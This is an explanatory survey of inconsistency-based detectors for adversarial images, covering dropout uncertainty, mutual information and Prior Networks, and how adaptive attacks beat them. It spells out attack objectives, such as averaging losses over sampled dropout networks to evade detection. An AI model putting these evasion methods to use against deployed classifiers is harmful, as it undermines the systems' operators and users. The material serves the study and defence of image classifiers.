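# Detecting adversarial examples by inconsistent predictions: dropout uncertainty, feature squeezing, model disagreement and their failures under adaptive attack

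## Adversarial examples and how a detector is tested

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an array of pixel values and produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. A final step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets the label wrong. The classifier under attack is called the victim network.

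In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep networks. For every network and every image they tried, they found a near-identical image that the network misclassified. In one set of photographs, barely visible changes made the network label every image "ostrich". Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network still classified about half the digits correctly under noise heavy enough to make them hard to read, while adversarial changes roughly one sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

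One response to adversarial examples is to build a classifier that is harder to fool. Another is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, which flags suspicious inputs so that the system can refuse them. Inconsistency-based detectors collect several predictions for the same input under slightly different conditions and flag the input when the predictions disagree. How well they seem to work depends heavily on which attack the tester chooses and what the attacker knows.

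### Targets and distances

An attack changes a clean image $x$ into an altered image $x'$, and $C(\cdot)$ is the label that the classifier gives. An untargeted attack succeeds if $x'$ gets any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs $C(x') = t$ for a class $t$ that the attacker picked beforehand. Targeted attacks generally take larger changes and succeed less often, according to the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021).

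Researchers measure the size of the distortion $x' - x$ with one of three norms. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. These norms can rank two distortions in opposite orders. In a 28 by 28 image of a digit with pixel values from 0 to 1, flipping one pixel from black to white gives a distortion of 1 under all three norms. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.01 gives an L0 distortion of 784, an L2 distortion of 0.28 and an L-infinity distortion of 0.01. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of the three is a perfect measure of what people notice.

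Three datasets are used often: MNIST (small grey digits), CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 colour pictures of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Results on one often don't hold on another, and MNIST in particular tends to make a defence look stronger than it is.

### The attacks that recur

Nearly all the attacks use the gradient of the network's loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training computes this gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. The same computation also gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, so an attacker can keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels to raise the loss.

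The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the correct label and $\epsilon$ the L-infinity limit. The attack moves every pixel up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, choosing the direction that should increase the loss. It works because these small changes add up. In a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, they shift the output by $\epsilon m n$, which can be large even for small $\epsilon$ when $n$ is in the thousands. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, one of the paper's networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

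The basic iterative method (BIM) takes the same step many times at a smaller size, clipping the result after each one so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced BIM and a targeted variant that moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

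Projected gradient descent (PGD) is BIM with a random starting point inside the permitted distortion, often with many restarts. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as a general method for finding the worst change within a limit:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, and the paper conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD therefore became the standard attack for testing defenses. The conjecture concerns the classifier's own loss, and an attack that must also evade a detector has to optimize a different function.

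The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) limits how many pixels it changes rather than how much it changes each one. It ranks pixels by how much each would raise the target class's score and lower the other classes' scores, changes the highest-ranked ones, and repeats. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used JSMA to get MNIST images classified as any chosen class 97% of the time while changing about 4% of the pixels.

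The C and W attack, which Carlini and Wagner published in 2016, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Its L2 version solves

$$\text{minimise } \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x')$$

$$f(x') = \max\left( \max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t, \; -\kappa \right)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for class $i$. The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second is positive as long as some other class outscores the target, reaches zero at a tie, and turns negative once the target leads. The constant $c$ balances the two. If it is too small the label never changes, and if it is too large the image ends up needlessly far away, so the attack finds a good value by binary search. A change of variables, $x' = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$, keeps every pixel in its valid range while the optimiser searches over $w$.

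The parameter $\kappa$ (kappa) sets the confidence of the result. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack's objective doesn't reward going beyond a tie, so the image ends up barely on the wrong side of the boundary between two classes. With $\kappa = 5$, the attack continues until the target's logit exceeds the runner-up's by 5, which makes the target about 150 times as probable as the runner-up. This matters for detectors because an image that has barely crossed a boundary may cross back after a slight disturbance. An attacker can make this less likely by raising $\kappa$, which adds some distortion.

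The attack's success depends on using logits rather than probabilities in the loss. Near a clean image, the probability of the target class is almost flat. For one loss that used probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured a gradient of about $2^{-20}$ there and about $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single $c$ could suit the whole search. Adding a detector's score to the objective can cause the same problem, and an evaluator may then credit the detector for a failure caused by bad scaling.

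Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran most of these attacks on one CIFAR-10 network, using 100 starting images per attack. Their results illustrate the trade-offs. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Seconds per image | Success | L-infinity | L2 | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (untargeted) | 0.02 | 85% | 0.016 | 0.863 | 99.7% |
| BIM (untargeted) | 0.2 | 92% | 0.008 | 0.368 | 99.3% |
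| JSMA (targeted) | 8.4 | 100% | 0.896 | 4.954 | 7.9% |
| C and W, L2 (targeted) | 10.4 | 100% | 0.034 | 0.288 | 76.8% |

A detector that catches FGSM has caught a cruder attack than C&W, since FGSM uses about 1/500 of the compute and changes the image three times as much.

### The general form of the detector

An inconsistency-based detector gathers predictions $p_1, \dots, p_n$ for an input $x$, reduces them to a disagreement score $s(x)$, and rejects the input if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The simplest score is the share of predictions that differ from the most common label. For example, if 18 of 30 predictions for a photograph are "frog" and 12 are "truck", the score is 0.4. Other scores compare whole probability vectors, so they change when confidence falls from 99% to 55%, even if the label stays the same.

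The operator sets $\tau$ on clean data, at a value that rejects only a tolerable share of ordinary inputs, say 5%. Needing no adversarial examples is an advantage. Xu and colleagues point out that the main alternative, training a second classifier to recognise attacks, tends to overfit the attacks in its training set.

The predictions have to differ in some respect, or there would be nothing to compare, and designers have varied three things:

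- The network's random state. Stochastic inference runs the model several times on one input with fresh randomness inside it. Dropout uncertainty, for example, switches off a random selection of units on each run.
- The input. The detector blurs the image, adds noise to it or reduces its colours, and compares the predictions before and after. Feature squeezing belongs here.
- The model. A second network, or a copy with slightly altered weights, labels the same image.

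Some designs combine these approaches. In every case, the victim network keeps its accuracy on the inputs the detector accepts. The drawbacks are the extra computation and any clean inputs the detector rejects.

### Why anyone expected disagreement

The idea goes back to the first explanation of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" in the space of images, hard to find by sampling at random around a clean image, and compared them to the rational numbers among the reals. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the comparison with a classifier of real numbers that errs only on rationals. The classifier looks perfect on randomly drawn numbers, which are practically never rational, yet every number has errors arbitrarily close to it. If adversarial images were like that, a small random change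 would restore the correct label, while a clean image would keep its label because nearly all the points around it are classified correctly.

Experimental support came from Kurakin and colleagues, who printed adversarial images, photographed the printouts with a phone and classified the photographs. They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of images that an attack caused the network to mislabel but that the network labels correctly again after a transformation. They selected images on which each attack had succeeded with at least 80% confidence while changing each pixel by at most 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. For these images, the destruction rate under photography was 5.1% for FGSM, 60.0% for BIM and 87.5% for the iterative attack that aimed at the least likely class. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80 or 90% of examples from the iterative attacks, whereas changes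 of brightness and contrast had little effect. The iterative attacks, which make finer changes than FGSM, were easier to undo, even when the network had been highly confident in the wrong label.

The reasoning is similar for variation between models. An attack tunes its change to the weights of one network, so the change may not fool a network with different weights. Xu and colleagues give the idea that one adversarial example may not fool every model as the basis for the whole family of detectors. The obstacle is transferability, which means that an example made for one network tends to fool others as well. Szegedy and colleagues had noticed this from the start.

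Later work soon challenged the view that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues followed the FGSM direction away from a clean image and found one continuous stretch of wrong labels rather than scattered points. They argue that the direction of the change matters far more than the exact point it reaches, which also explains why different networks so often agree on the same wrong class. They also tested whether averaging the predictions of several networks would remove the errors, but an ensemble of twelve still misclassified 87.9% of the examples made against just one member. Boundary Tilting also questions how training would create such pockets. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews earlier explanations and likewise counts the discovery that adversarial examples fill dense regions as evidence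 against the pocket view.

In the printing experiment, Kurakin and colleagues made no effort to help their examples survive, and they presented their success rates as a lower bound on what an attack that modelled the camera could achieve. Later attacks proved them right. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an attack that optimises over a range of transformations at once and produces images, and even solid objects, that stay adversarial across them. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), plain FGSM and PGD changes did not survive a printer, and the network labelled the photographs correctly. When the attack computed its loss on predictions for the printed and photographed image, accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many settings, within the same tight limits on distortion.

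Adversarial examples are therefore fragile only when the attacker has not optimised them for robustness. In the 2024 result, however, the examples that survived printing worked poorly as digital files, which helps the defender. A detector that compared the file with the photograph might still catch them, at least until an attacker optimised for both.

### What the attacker knows

A detection rate therefore means little unless we know which type of attacker the detector faced. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against three types of attacker, and most later work uses their scheme.

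The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the victim network, which makes the attack static. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters, and searches for an input that both fools the classifier and passes the detector, which makes the attack adaptive. When the detector relies on randomness, this attacker knows how the system draws its random numbers but cannot predict the next draw. The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data, runs an adaptive attack on it, and relies on the resulting adversarial examples transferring to the defender's system.

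Results for one of the ten detectors varied widely with how much the attacker knew. Grosse and colleagues had built it by retraining an MNIST classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of the examples that the zero-knowledge attacker made with the C and W attack. The perfect-knowledge attacker evaded it every time, and the average L2 distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The limited-knowledge attacker succeeded 98% of the time, with distortion 4% higher than the same transfer attack needed without a detector.

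Even among static attacks, a detector's measured performance depends on which attack is used. Another of the ten detectors, by Metzen and colleagues, caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples on CIFAR-10. Against the C&W attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

An adaptive attack needs a loss function that gradient descent can minimise and that is lowest when the input fools both the classifier and the detector. Writing a good one takes skill, and Carlini and Wagner warn that the obvious choice often makes a defence look much stronger than it is. A successful attack therefore proves that the detector can be fooled at that distortion, but a failed one may only mean that the attack needed a better loss function.

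### Counting the alarms

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector flags. The bypass rate is the share it accepts. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold $\tau$ raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, and the ROC curve plots one against the other for every value of $\tau$. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen clean input. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

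AUC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it gives equal weight to thresholds nobody would use, including those that reject half of all clean inputs. Accuracy is a worse measure, because a score of 60% can come from a useful detector that never raises a false alarm or from a useless one that flags nearly everything. Carlini and Wagner ask for at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

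Even a good pair of rates can disappoint in use, because attacks are rare. For their joint detector Xu and colleagues report a detection rate of 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false positives around 5%, all against static attacks. Suppose a service receives 100,000 images and 100 of them are attacks. The detector catches 85. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean images, which is 4,995. Out of 5,080 alarms, fewer than 2% are real. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

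$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Cutting the false positive rate to 1% raises the share of alarms that are real to about 8%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.09%, and published evaluations rarely report results near that rate.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. If it only asks the user for another photograph, a 5% false alarm rate may be tolerable. An attacker who evades the detector 15% of the time has about an 80% chance of at least one success in ten tries, if the tries are independent. Those ten tries would also set off an average of 8.5 alarms from the same source, compared with 0.5 for a clean user sending ten images. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that an online service could use a detector to identify malicious clients, even if it cannot trust any single alarm.

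## Dropout: running one network many times

Researchers developed dropout to reduce overfitting, which occurs when a network memorises its training images instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. At each training step, the software sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero, often half of a layer. The remaining units have to produce the right label without them, so the network learns not to depend on any single unit. After training, engineers normally switch every unit back on and scale the weights to compensate, so the network gives the same probabilities every time it processes the same image.

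A dropout detector keeps dropping units at random after training, so each pass over an image uses a different "thinned" network. The detector then compares the outputs. Any network trained with dropout can do this without retraining. Fifty passes can take up to fifty times as long as one, although the layers before the first dropout layer need to run only once.

### The Bayesian interpretation

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed disagreement among the thinned networks as a sign of attack. They assumed that natural images lie on a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays, and that an adversarial change moves an image off this surface. The network had no training data there, so its answers should be uncertain. Its softmax probability is a poor guide to that uncertainty, because an attack can raise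 the probability of a wrong label close to 100%.

For a better measure, they turned to a result by Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, whereas a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over sets of weights, called the posterior, which gives more probability to sets that fit the training data. Near the training data, all the plausible sets make much the same prediction because they all fit that data. Further away, their predictions can differ, and the spread shows how uncertain the prediction is given the data.

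Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size. Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout approximates it by bringing the distribution over thinned networks closer to the posterior of a related model, the deep Gaussian process. On this interpretation, fifty passes with dropout are fifty draws from an approximate posterior. The argument for the detector therefore holds only if the approximation is good and adversarial images lie where the posterior is broad.

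### The uncertainty score

Let $p_1, \dots, p_T$ be the probability vectors from $T$ passes over the same image. The score is the mean squared norm of the outputs minus the squared norm of the mean output:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \|p_i\|^2 - \left\| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i \right\|^2$$

Suppose a network with two classes gives (0.9, 0.1) on each of four runs. Each output has a squared norm of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The mean output is the same vector, so $U = 0.82 - 0.82 = 0$. Now suppose two runs give (0.9, 0.1) and two give (0.1, 0.9). Each output still has a squared norm of 0.82, but the mean is (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared norm of 0.5, so $U = 0.82 - 0.5 = 0.32$.

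The score is the sum over classes of the variance in each class's probability across the runs. (Feinman and colleagues average over classes instead, which only changes the scale.) It measures disagreement between runs and ignores uncertainty within each run, so four runs of (0.5, 0.5) also score 0, even though each gives both classes equal probability. If half the runs give (0.9, 0.1) and half give (0.7, 0.3), $U$ is 0.02 even though every run picks the same class.

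### The original results, and a warning in them

Feinman and colleagues used 50 passes and tested networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. The networks correctly classified 98.7% of clean test images on MNIST, 82.6% on CIFAR-10 and 92.2% on SVHN. They attacked the networks with FGSM, JSMA, an L0 version of the C&W attack and two versions of BIM. One version of BIM stopped as soon as the label changed, while the other ran for a fixed number of steps, well past that point.

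For every adversarial image, they also made a noisy one with a random change of the same size, and they counted any alarm on a noisy image as a false alarm. This test is stricter than one that uses only clean images, because a detector that reacts to any disturbance would fail it.

The detector also used a second feature, the density estimate, which measures how close the values in the network's last hidden layer lie to those of training images from the predicted class. A logistic regression combined the two features using learned weights. Over all the attacks together, the combined detector reached an AUC of 92.59% on MNIST, 85.54% on CIFAR-10 and 90.20% on SVHN, so these figures don't reflect dropout alone. The regression was also trained on adversarial examples made with the same attacks it was tested on, which loses the advantage of setting a threshold from clean data alone.

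The researchers also reported how often each feature moved in the expected direction when an attack altered an image. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | Uncertainty rose | Density fell | AUC of the combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7% | 70.1% | 72.23% |
| BIM, stopped when the label changed | 83.4% | 76.4% | 81.05% |
| BIM, run well past that point | 4.0% | 98.8% | 95.41% |
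| JSMA | 93.5% | 91.5% | 91.52% |
| C and W, L0 | 92.9% | 92.4% | 92.17% |

The most important result in the table is that when BIM ran well past the decision boundary, only 4.0% of adversarial images had higher uncertainty than their originals. In the other 96%, the thinned networks agreed at least as closely on the wrong label as they had on the right one. On MNIST the share with higher uncertainty was 60.7%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. The combined detector still did well against this attack on CIFAR-10, presumably because of the density estimate. But the density estimate can fail too. When Carlini and Wagner ran their L2 attack on CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals.

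The simplest explanation is that dropout detects closeness to a boundary between classes and depends little on distance from natural images. The boundary is in a slightly different place for each thinned network, so an image just past it gets different predictions from different networks, while an image far past it gets the same wrong prediction from all of them. The longer BIM attack was static, and it defeated the dropout score just by continuing after the images had crossed the boundary. It changed the CIFAR-10 images by an average L2 distance of 2.14, compared with 0.48 for the version that stopped early.

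Feinman and colleagues concluded from the same table that uncertainty generally rises. It does in the other four rows, but an attacker can choose the attack in the remaining row, where it does not.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner tested the dropout score on its own, with 30 passes and a threshold of 0.02. On MNIST it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples with fewer than 1% false alarms. Against the static C&W attack it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The better result on CIFAR-10 was unusual, because several other detectors they examined worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset.

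Their first adaptive attack treated the detector as an extra class, a trick that had already beaten detectors built from a second network. For a classifier with $N$ classes and logits $Z(x)_i$, they defined the score of class $N+1$ as

$$G(x)_{N+1} = (1 + U(x) - \tau) \cdot \max_i Z(x)_i$$

and left the other scores unchanged. When $U(x)$ is above the threshold $\tau$, the extra class outscores every real one. An image can then reach the target class only if its uncertainty is below the threshold, and the ordinary C&W attack can search for such an image. In practice the search went badly, and the detector still caught 60% of the results.

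Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the same scale problem that had led them to use logits in the C&W attack. $U$ is computed from softmax probabilities, so no single value of the constant $c$ worked throughout the search, and gradient descent rarely found the adversarial examples that existed.

The BIM results suggest another difficulty, which Carlini and Wagner don't mention. Uncertainty is low around a clean image, high near the boundary and low again deep inside the wrong class, so a search that tries to keep uncertainty low at every step has to pass through a region where it is high.

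Their second attack left $U$ out of the objective altogether. They drew $K$ thinned networks, fixed the random choices in each, and added up the C&W losses over all of them:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\left( \max_{i \neq t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t, \; -\kappa \right)$$

Here $Z_j$ gives the logits of the $j$th thinned network and $t$ is the target class. Each term stops falling once its network's logit for $t$ exceeds all the others by $\kappa$, so the optimiser can then reduce the loss only through networks that have not reached this margin. If $K$ is large enough, an image that fools all the sampled networks will probably also fool the next ones the defender draws. If every network gives nearly the same confident answer, $U$ is small even though the attack does not minimise it directly. Every term uses logits, so the problem of scale disappears too.

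This attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector 98% of the time. It is an early example of a general method in which the attacker averages over the defender's randomness instead of trying to predict it.

### Why Carlini and Wagner called it "not completely broken"

The attack had to make larger changes. The average L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over an image, these are changes of about 34 levels per pixel on MNIST and 5 levels per colour value on CIFAR-10, on a scale of 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner judged that the MNIST changes were almost noticeable and the CIFAR-10 changes were still invisible.

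They considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken. It increased the distortion an attack needed on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The density estimate required slightly more distortion than dropout on MNIST, 3.81, but didn't work at all on CIFAR-10.

Their explanation is transferability. Even an attacker who knows every weight can't tell which units will be missing on the next pass, so the altered image has to fool many different networks. That is almost the same task as fooling a network whose weights the attacker has never seen. On CIFAR-10, examples that transferred between separately trained networks needed about four times the distortion of ordinary ones, which accounts for most of the fivefold increase.

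In a limited-knowledge attack, Carlini and Wagner trained two dropout networks on different subsets of the data, attacked one and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other. On MNIST, 90% of the examples transferred. Increasing the distortion by another 15%, to 4.23, raised that to 98%. They saw it as a point in the defence's favour that full knowledge of the network had become little more useful to an attacker than partial knowledge.

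By the same reasoning, dropout can make an attack at most as hard as a transfer attack, and transfer attacks work. Carlini and Wagner thought that randomisation might succeed as a detector if someone found a way to eliminate transferability, and in 2017 they called this the most promising direction for future work. But transferability is unlikely to disappear between thinned networks. They share all their weights and differ only in which units are missing, so they have a lot in common for one adversarial example to exploit.

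### Entropy and mutual information

Dropout may have failed because variance is a crude measure of uncertainty. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compared several measures and distinguished two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. For example, a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 stays ambiguous however much training data the network has had. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more training data would reduce it. A detector should respond to epistemic uncertainty, because one that responds to aleatoric uncertainty will also flag genuine digits that are merely ambiguous.

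Let $\hat p$ be the mean of the $T$ probability vectors, and let $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ be the entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Predictive entropy is $H(\hat p)$ and includes both kinds of uncertainty. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual runs and leaves the epistemic part:

$$I = H(\hat p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} H(p_i)$$

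In the two-class example, with natural logarithms, the measures come out as follows.

| Outputs of four runs | Variance score $U$ | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| All (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two (0.9, 0.1), two (0.1, 0.9) | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

Predictive entropy can't distinguish four uncertain predictions from two pairs of confident predictions that disagree. Mutual information and $U$ both can. Smith and Gal showed that the two measures are related, since the variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information. Feinman and colleagues were therefore already using an approximation of mutual information, and switching to the exact measure could bring only a modest gain.

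Smith and Gal also pointed out that neither measure is independent of the attack. Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so an attack that lowers the entropy by driving the probability of one class towards 100% also forces mutual information down. An attacker who only wants a confident wrong label therefore works against the detector, even without knowing that it exists.

A test of the measures on realistic images used a network pre-trained on ImageNet, whose last layer was retrained with dropout to tell cats from dogs. Each image went through the network 20 times, and the negatives included both clean and noisy images. Against BIM, at the smaller of two attack strengths, predictive entropy had an AUC of 7% and mutual information had an AUC of 73%. Against a version of BIM with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, the AUCs were 5% and 66%. Against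 FGSM, they were 43% and 56%.

An AUC of 7% is far worse than guessing. It means the network was nearly always less uncertain about the adversarial images than about the clean and noisy ones, much as in the BIM row of the 2017 table. Reversing the rule would raise the AUC to 93%, but only against attackers who overshoot, and an attacker can easily stop sooner.

Smith and Gal didn't regard dropout as a convincing defence. They trained a second model to compress MNIST digits to two numbers, and used it to map the dropout network's uncertainty across the image space. The map had holes, which were regions far from any training digit where the images were meaningless shapes but the network was still confident. It confidently classified one such shape as a "2". They attributed the holes to dropout being an approximation that tends to capture one region of plausible weights and miss the others.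 A small ensemble of separately trained dropout networks closed some of the holes, and they hoped that better approximations would close more.

### Better approximations to the posterior

Six years later, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested that hope in *Attacking Bayes*. They began with the code behind the cats-and-dogs result and found three errors. Normalisation statistics leaked between test images that the network processed together. The program cropped the noisy images wrongly. It also applied softmax twice when computing the attack's loss. The second softmax distorts the gradients the attack depends on by pushing the probabilities closer together. With two classes, for example, it turns an output of (1, 0) into (0.73, 0.27).

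These errors caused the network to accept the noisy images and reject the clean and adversarial ones, which made the ROC curves look good. After Feng and colleagues fixed the code, detection was no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over total uncertainty. So the 73% is not evidence that the method works, though the mathematics relating the measures still holds.

They found similar problems in claims that Bayesian networks resist attack without any detector. Two papers had reported 97% accuracy on MNIST under PGD, but numerical overflow had set many gradients to zero, so the attack often had no direction to follow. Correcting the overflow and a double softmax reduced accuracy under the attack to 2.19%.

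They then ran their own experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, which has small pictures of clothes instead of digits. They compared dropout with three other approximations to the posterior. The most accurate, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, draws samples that converge on the true posterior, but it's too slow for networks with more than a few hundred thousand weights. Two of their three attacks, FGSM and a 40-step PGD, were designed only to change the label and used the average prediction of ten sampled networks. The third, PGD+, was a stronger version of PGD that added 40 steps to lower the uncertainty.

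To score a detector, they mixed clean and adversarial images half and half, rejected the most uncertain ones and measured accuracy on the rest, averaging over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Random rejection scores 50%. If the network gets every clean image right and every adversarial one wrong, a perfect detector scores about 85%, and one that throws out all the clean images first scores about 15%. (The paper treats the curves as straight lines and gives 87.5% and 12.5%.)

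| Dataset and method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| FashionMNIST, dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| FashionMNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |

The results in the FGSM column look excellent, partly because FGSM left some of the images correctly classified. Against PGD, dropout did far worse than random rejection on all three datasets, even though PGD did not target uncertainty. The network's predictions were most certain on the adversarial images. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better, and on MNIST it stayed above chance even against PGD+. A more faithful posterior therefore seems to help, but on FashionMNIST, which is only a little harder, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also fell below 50%.

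This result is compatible with the seemingly milder one from 2017, because the two studies treated the size of the change to the image differently. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest change that worked and found that dropout made it larger. Feng and colleagues allowed any change up to a standard limit, which for CIFAR-10 was 8/255 per colour value. Changing every value by that amount gives an L2 distortion of 1.74, more than the 1.1 that had been enough to beat dropout. Dropout does force an attacker to make a larger change, but that change is still within the limit researchers ordinarily allow.

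### Prior Networks

Drawing many samples is slow, and the designer has little control over where the samples disagree. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tried to fix both problems by training a network to predict the disagreement directly. A Prior Network outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class in a single pass. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over probability vectors. The predicted probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c / \alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the $\alpha_c$. A larger $\alpha_0$ means the distribution clusters more tightly around that prediction.

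For example, outputs of (90, 10) and (0.9, 0.1) both give the first class a 90% probability. With an output of (90, 10), nearly all the probability vectors in the distribution are close to (0.9, 0.1), as if the members of an ensemble had agreed, while with an output of (0.9, 0.1), most are near (1, 0) or (0, 1), as if the members had disagreed. A formula gives the mutual information directly from the outputs, without sampling.

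The main advantage is that the network can be trained to be uncertain on chosen inputs. Malinin and Gales trained theirs to give concentrated distributions on CIFAR-10 images and flat ones on images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with different classes. They trained a second version to be uncertain about FGSM examples as well.

They measured a joint success rate, which counts an attack only if it changes the label and also passes the detector. They set the threshold so that this rate equalled the share of clean images rejected. If the detector can't distinguish successful attacks from clean images, and every attack changes the label, the rate is 50%. Static BIM attacks and their momentum version had joint success rates above 90% against both dropout and an ordinary network, which again means that their predictions were more certain on adversarial images than on clean ones. The rate reached 80%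 against the plain Prior Network and never exceeded 15% against the version trained on FGSM examples.

Their adaptive attack took the network's output for the clean image, swapped the values of the two most likely classes and searched for an altered image that produced the swapped output. The swap changes the label but leaves entropy and mutual information unchanged. The attack worked almost every time against an ordinary network, but against the two Prior Networks it produced the target class only 45% and 40% of the time, after many more steps. Malinin and Gales took this as a sign that, with appropriate measures of uncertainty, adversarial attacks "are not a great security concern", though they also asked for tests against stronger attacks.

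In their next paper, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), they found that the objective of the 2018 attack on Prior Networks, which was to match the whole swapped Dirichlet distribution, was hard to optimise. Matching only the swapped class probabilities made a stronger attack. Some of the apparent robustness in 2018 may therefore have come from a bad loss function, as with Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on dropout.

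With the stronger objective and up to 1,000 steps, the attack reached the 50% ceiling on joint success rate against an ordinary network, one with standard adversarial training, and dropout. Dropout was only marginally harder to beat than the other two. The joint success rate on CIFAR-10 was 25% against an improved Prior Network, which was trained to be uncertain about adversarial examples. The Prior Network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100.

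That 25% is the best result for an uncertainty-based detector under adaptive attack in this line of work. But the detector's designers ran the attack themselves, used only L-infinity attacks, and left the C&W attack for future work. Since training on adversarial examples also makes the classifier harder to fool, a low joint success rate doesn't show how much of the improvement came from detection.

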